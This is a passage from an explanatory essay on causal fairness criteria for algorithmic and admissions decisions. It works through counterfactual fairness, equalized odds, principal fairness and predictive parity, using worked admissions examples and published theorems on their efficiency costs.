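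Silva also stresses that a fair predictor may use background factors inferred from the data. In their study of law students, Kusner and colleagues assume that an unobserved trait, "knowledge", affects college grades, admission test scores and first-year law grades. They estimate each student's knowledge, allowing for race and sex, and base predictions on that estimate. Another of their methods bases predictions on residuals, the part of each score that race and sex do not account for.

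Without the E·M term in the simulation, the residual is the score minus 58 or 50, and it is the same in both worlds. In the full model, the score combines three noise terms that the college can't separate. The college can average over their likely values, but that average is a function of race and score, so using it satisfies the rule only approximately. A college with more measurements of each applicant could satisfy the rule more closely.

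No data can fully settle how close a college's admissions policy comes to counterfactual fairness. Silva describes two models of how a protected attribute affects a measurement. In one, each person has a single error term that stays the same when the attribute changes; in the other, the error term may change too. No experiment can distinguish the two models, but which predictors are counterfactually fair depends on which model is true. Similarly, a college can observe the distribution of scores in each group, but not the score an applicant would have had in the other group. Whatever the two distributions are, they fit a model in which everyone would keep the same rank within the other group, and under that model admitting the top half of each group is exactly fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues have good reason to doubt that ranks would stay the same in real life, but the choice between cutoffs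 and a lottery depends on this judgment.

Silva was mainly responding to Rosenblatt and Witter's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022). Demographic parity means equal rates of favorable decisions across groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves one direction of their claim in simple models, showing that counterfactual fairness implies parity when no hidden factor influences both the protected attribute and the other variables. The simulation meets that condition, so any counterfactually fair policy that fills the class admits half of each group.

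A rule can satisfy parity and still treat the same person differently across worlds. Silva shows this with scores standardized within each group, which satisfy parity even though a person's standardized score may differ between worlds. Admitting the top half of each group in the simulation is another example. With parity alone, the college therefore loses only about 1,000 of the 39,000 graduates it could have had. Almost all of the loss comes from also requiring each applicant's chances to match across worlds.

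Silva takes more seriously the objection that admitting a student from a disadvantaged group on a counterfactual prediction may not be good for her if she is still less likely to graduate. He answers that institutions can share the burden of failure, for instance through public funds or an easy transfer to a program that suits her better. This is a reasonable argument for giving more people a chance even if fewer graduate, but it does not support the lottery, which reduces the number of graduates without admitting more of the target group than the top-half policy does.

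### Later work on the cost

Prediction studies usually find a much smaller loss than the one in the admissions example. Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 law students to compare a model that used every feature with two counterfactually fair models. The typical error in predicted first-year grades rose from 0.873 to 0.918 for the fair model that used residuals and to 0.929 for the one that used inferred knowledge, increases of about 5% and 6%.

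*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives the smallest possible loss, assuming that each person has exactly one counterfactual. The best fair prediction is then an average of the best unrestricted predictions for the person and their counterfactual, weighted by the size of each group. This assumption holds for the simulation without the E·M term. A target-group applicant who scores 50 has a 50% chance of a degree, and her counterpart in group a0, who scores 58, has a 70% chance. The fair prediction for both is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 70%, or about 63%.

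For squared error, the loss is the variance of the group indicator times the average squared difference between the two predictions. For this pair it is 2/9 × 0.2², or about 0.009, on top of an unavoidable error of 0.21 to 0.25. The averaged prediction still rises with the score in each group, so ranking applicants by it would give the cutoffs of 58 and 50. In the full model an applicant has many possible counterfactual scores, so the formula does not apply and the loss is greater.

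Stricter rules can again force a constant predictor, even when race has a uniform effect. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) split the loss by causal path. In their linear example, a protected attribute affects an outcome both directly and through a mediator, W. The attribute shifts W by a constant, so subtracting that shift would leave a useful counterfactually fair predictor. But they require that the direct and indirect effects each be zero, so one can't cancel the other. The predictor must then ignore W and give everyone the same value. Part of the resulting loss comes from discarding individual differences in W that are unrelated to the protected attribute.

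More recent work mostly treats fairness as a matter of degree. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. Accuracy usually falls as the penalty grows, and if the penalty dominates, the model can avoid it entirely by learning a constant function, the predictive equivalent of the lottery. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), however, reports that one neural network method greatly reduced the estimated effect of gender on predictions with little loss of accuracy. Its performance fell between that of a flexible machine learning model and that of a standard linear one.

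*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) compares methods on synthetic data in which high values in one group correspond to low values in the other. A method that used only inferred background factors was perfectly fair and had a relative error of 110.67. The new method was equally fair and reduced the error to 100.99. A method aimed at demographic parity reduced it further, to 85.34, but violated counterfactual fairness because it matched high scorers in one group with high scorers in the other rather than with low scorers.

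## How do principal fairness and related rules lower both diversity and graduation?

Principal fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual predictive parity all let a college favor applicants with high scores, so none of them requires a lottery in the simulation. Nilforoshan and colleagues used linear programming to find the best policy under each rule, again with λ = 1/4, and plotted its number of target-group students against its number of graduates. None of the three policies is on the Pareto frontier, and for each one the college could choose another policy with more target-group students and more graduates.

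Nilforoshan and his coauthors plotted these results as points on a graph and gave no table. They described the gap as "quite stark" only in some instances, citing the lottery as an example. The lottery also satisfies principal fairness and equalized odds, so the best policy under either rule has at least as much utility as the lottery.

### More conditions than cutoffs

Only policies with a cutoff for each group can be efficient, so a college with two groups has two cutoffs to choose. If it fills all its places, one cutoff determines the other. That leaves one free choice, which is usually enough to satisfy one condition.

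Equalized odds imposes two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate if admitted and one for those who would not. Principal fairness imposes three: one for applicants who would graduate whether or not they are admitted, one for those who would graduate only if admitted, and one for those who would never graduate. Predictive parity imposes only one, so the number of conditions alone does not rule out an efficient policy.

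A college can meet the extra conditions by choosing the probability of admission at each score. But it then has to give up a strict score cutoff in at least one group, so it could swap some admitted applicants for rejected ones and get more graduates with the same number of target-group students.

### Inframarginality

It may seem odd that a sensible cutoff doesn't satisfy these conditions by itself. Suppose the college in the 300-applicant example had 160 seats and admitted every high scorer and nobody else. It would apply the same standard to both groups, and applicants with the same score would have the same chance of graduating. Yet the admission rates would differ:

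| Applicants | Majority admitted | Target group admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Would graduate if admitted | 96 of 128 (75%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |
| Would not graduate if admitted | 24 of 72 (33%) | 8 of 44 (18%) |

The majority has higher rates in both rows because more of its applicants have high scores. Whether a college applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats applicants near the cutoff, or margin, but error rates also depend on applicants far from it. Economists and statisticians call this problem inframarginality.

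Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same effect in their diabetes example. At the 1.5% cutoff, doctors would screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it, because the two groups have different distributions of risk.

### Equalized odds with 300 applicants

With the original 150 seats, let H0 and L0 again be the admission chances of majority applicants with high and low scores, and H1 and L1 the chances in the target group. Equalized odds requires

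- (3/4)·H0 + (1/4)·L0 = (4/7)·H1 + (3/7)·L1, for applicants who would graduate if admitted;
- (1/3)·H0 + (2/3)·L0 = (2/11)·H1 + (9/11)·L1, for applicants who would not.

The weights are the shares of high and low scorers among these applicants. For instance, 96 of the 128 majority applicants who would graduate have high scores, so the weight for high scorers is 3/4. The college must also fill its 150 seats, so 120·H0 + 80·L0 + 40·H1 + 60·L1 = 150.

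These three equations leave one of the four chances free. For any λ below about 13, the best choice is H1 = 1, which gives the first column below. The numbers are expected values, so they need not be whole.

| | Best policy under equalized odds | A policy on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Majority high scorers admitted | 99.8 | 101 |
| Majority low scorers admitted | 2.0 | 0 |
| Target-group high scorers admitted | 40 | 40 |
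| Target-group low scorers admitted | 8.2 | 9 |
| All target-group students | 48.2 | 49 |
| Expected graduates | 115.9 | 116.4 |

Under the compliant policy, the college admits, in each group, 63% of applicants who would graduate if admitted and 29% of those who would not. To reach these rates, it admits two low scorers from the majority group and rejects 20 high scorers from the same group. Replacing those two with rejected high scorers would add 0.8 graduates, which is the policy's entire loss at this level of diversity. The lottery produces 24 fewer graduates than a frontier policy that also admits 50 target-group students.

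The rule lowers diversity only in comparison with policies such as the one in the second column. An unconstrained decision maker with λ = 1/4 would admit 40 target-group students and expect 120 graduates. Under equalized odds, she would have to admit about eight more target-group students and expect four fewer graduates.

Principal fairness is much more restrictive in this small example. If 70% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers would graduate even if rejected, the three conditions and the number of seats give four equations for four unknowns, and the lottery is the only solution. This is largely because there are only two score levels. With the simulation's continuous scores, the college has many more probabilities to adjust.

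### Theorem 1 and "almost every" distribution

The paper's Theorem 1 generalizes the counting argument. It assumes that decision makers rank applicants within each group in the same order, that applicants from every group can be worth admitting, and that utility has a smooth distribution, without clumps of applicants at exactly the same value. Under these assumptions, for almost every joint distribution of applicants' information and potential outcomes, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true of any policy that satisfies principal fairness, including versions that compare only applicants with the same covariates W, as long as W takes finitely many values.

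The theorem also covers path-specific rules that hold less information fixed than the college has. Such a rule imposes separate conditions for each value of W, so when W has two or more values, the cutoffs again have too many conditions to satisfy.

In their talk slides, Nilforoshan and colleagues explain "almost every" with an example in which scores can be low, medium or high. A distribution of scores is then three shares that add up to 100%, such as 5%, 5% and 90%, and corresponds to a point in a triangle. A statement holds for almost every distribution if the exceptions cover no area, as with a line or a few isolated points. A point picked at random then has zero probability of being an exception. With more combinations of information and outcomes, the triangle becomes a shape with more dimensions, and volume replaces area. Spaces with infinitely many dimensions have no suitable measure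 of volume, so the proof uses a mathematical substitute called prevalence.

The proof for equalized odds has three steps:

1. The condition on one kind of applicant, together with the budget, leaves at most one efficient policy that could comply.
2. Shifting some applicants of the other kind across that policy's cutoffs breaks the second condition, so the policy complies only by coincidence.
3. Prevalence extends this from small changes around one distribution to the whole space of distributions.

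This argument does not depend on the rule being causal. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, which uses observed outcomes.

In the 300-applicant example, if about 41.9% of the target group had high scores instead of 40%, one policy on the frontier would satisfy equalized odds exactly, and the rule would cause no loss. At 41% or 43% there would be a tiny loss. Theorem 1 proves that a loss almost always exists but does not establish how large it is.

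If many applicants have exactly the same utility, an efficient policy can comply without relying on coincidence. The paper's appendix describes a population in which half of the applicants are tied at the cutoff. The college can choose among them without losing utility, so it can equalize the rates, even after any small change to the distribution. This works only if the college can tell which tied applicants are more likely to graduate. It can't do this with the admissions utility, because applicants from the same group with equal utility also have equal chances of a degree.

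### Approximate equality

Theorem 1 concerns exact equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers allow a small difference between groups, but maintain that "the spirit of the critique" also applies to approximate constraints.

The small example gives some reason for doubt. Suppose the college admits 102 majority high scorers, all 40 target-group high scorers and 8 target-group low scorers. This policy is on the frontier, with 48 target-group students and 116.8 expected graduates. Among applicants who would graduate, the college admits 63.8% of the majority and 62.9% of the target group. Among those who would not, it admits 28.3% of the majority and 29.1% of the target group. Both gaps are under one percentage point, so a rule that allows a one-point gap would let the college keep this policy, with no loss of diversity or graduates.

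With a tolerance, one can also no longer say that the rule is inefficient for almost every distribution. Around each distribution for which an efficient policy complies exactly, there are others for which it complies approximately, and together these have nonzero volume. If the groups differ greatly, a tolerance of one point may still leave a substantial loss, but someone would have to measure it case by case.

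*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) takes this more gradual view, treating group fairness as a second objective alongside the decision maker's utility. It characterizes the best decision rules for both partial and exact fairness. For some fairness metrics, these rules include upper-bound thresholds, which select people *below* a cutoff and so favor those less likely to succeed.

### Predictive parity

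Counterfactual predictive parity has only one condition, so the college can usually satisfy it with a pair of cutoffs. Whether these cutoffs are efficient depends on which group is more likely to graduate.

Every decision maker with λ ≥ 0 prefers a cutoff, measured as a chance of graduating, that is no higher for the target group than for the majority. If the target group has lower graduation rates, its rejected applicants are less likely to graduate on average than the majority's, for two reasons. A lower cutoff admits target-group applicants who would fall just below the majority's cutoff, and even below a common cutoff, the majority's applicants have better chances on average. To equalize the rejected pools, the college has to set a stricter standard for the target group than for the majority.

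Proposition 2 makes this precise for beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the chances of graduating in each group follow such a curve with mean μ and a common concentration parameter v > 2, and μ(a0) > μ(a1) > 1/v, then any policy that satisfies predictive parity is strongly dominated. The chances in the simulation don't follow beta distributions exactly, but the predictive parity policy that Nilforoshan and colleagues plot is dominated there too.

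In the 300-applicant example, the best policy under this rule for λ = 1/4 is to reject all 140 low scorers, along with 5.7 high scorers from the majority and 4.3 from the target group. One in 15 applicants in each rejected pool is then a high scorer, and 42.7% of each pool would have graduated. The college admits 35.7 target-group students and expects 120 graduates. It could have had the same 120 graduates with 40 target-group students, so the rule produces a less diverse class than a committee that cared only about graduation could choose. (High scorers are all alike here, so this policy is dominated but not strongly dominated.)

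The result reverses if the group the college wants to favor is also more likely to graduate. Making the rejected pools equal then requires a lower cutoff for that group, and some decision maker with a positive λ would choose those cutoffs even without the fairness rule.

Proposition 2 also omits the case where a college has enough places to admit the entire target group. If it does, predictive parity holds automatically because only one group has rejected applicants. In the small example, this is the frontier policy with 100 target-group students.

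### Imai and Jiang's case for principal fairness

The statisticians who proposed principal fairness, Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, start from the idea that one should not discriminate among people whom a decision would affect in the same way. Their main example is a judge who detains or releases people awaiting trial. They sort people by whether they would commit a new crime in each case, and give made-up numbers for two groups of 500:

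| Type of person | Group A | Group B | Share detained in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (new crime either way) | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Preventable (only if released) | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash (only if detained) | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe (no new crime either way) | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge treats each type the same in both groups. But of the people who go on to commit a new crime, the judge has detained 60% in group A and 50% in group B. This difference arises because group A contains more people of the dangerous type, but an auditor who saw only the difference might suspect bias. Counterfactual equalized odds has a similar problem because it combines the dangerous and preventable types. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66% of group A and 62% of group B.

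Imai and Jiang also note that their rule does not require anyone to imagine changing a person's race. If the groups have the same mix of types at each value of W, a set of background factors such as family circumstances and history, then principal fairness within each value also implies equal detention rates and equal accuracy there. Imai and Jiang caution that W may be a proxy for race, in which case conditioning on it could permit discrimination.

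Imai and Jiang concede that inframarginality applies to principal fairness as it does to statistical rules. By inframarginality they mean that a condition can hold within subpopulations but fail overall. They do not consider how much complying with principal fairness might reduce the number of good outcomes. Their March 2022 draft does not answer the critique by Nilforoshan and colleagues, which was published later.

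However, a judge or a college never sees anyone's type, because each person has only one observable outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, base their objection on this. They imagine doctors choosing cancer patients for surgery. At any severity of illness, surgery saves the same share of men and women, but the men tend to be more severely ill. The doctors operate on everyone above a severity of 1/2, whatever their sex, since severe cases benefit most. They treat 7/8 of the men whom surgery would save but only 1/2 of such women, which violates principal fairness.

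Doctors with perfect foresight and 100 operations available could have found the 100 men and 100 women whom surgery would save and treated half of each group, so that every operation saved a life. Real doctors know only how severe each case is. They could equalize the two rates only by passing over some patients for others less likely to benefit, so fewer patients would survive.

Plečko and Bareinboim instead propose "benefit fairness", which requires that people with the same expected benefit, given what the decision maker can observe, have the same chance of treatment in every group. They prove that at least one policy with the best total outcome always satisfies this rule. The rule allows large gaps in treatment between groups. In their example, doctors operate on 75% of men and 25% of women. If part of the difference in benefit comes from discrimination, they would adjust for it with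 a further causal rule.

In admissions, benefit fairness would suit a college that wanted to cause as many additional degrees as possible, but not a decision maker with a positive λ, who would favor the target-group applicant whenever two applicants would gain equally from admission.
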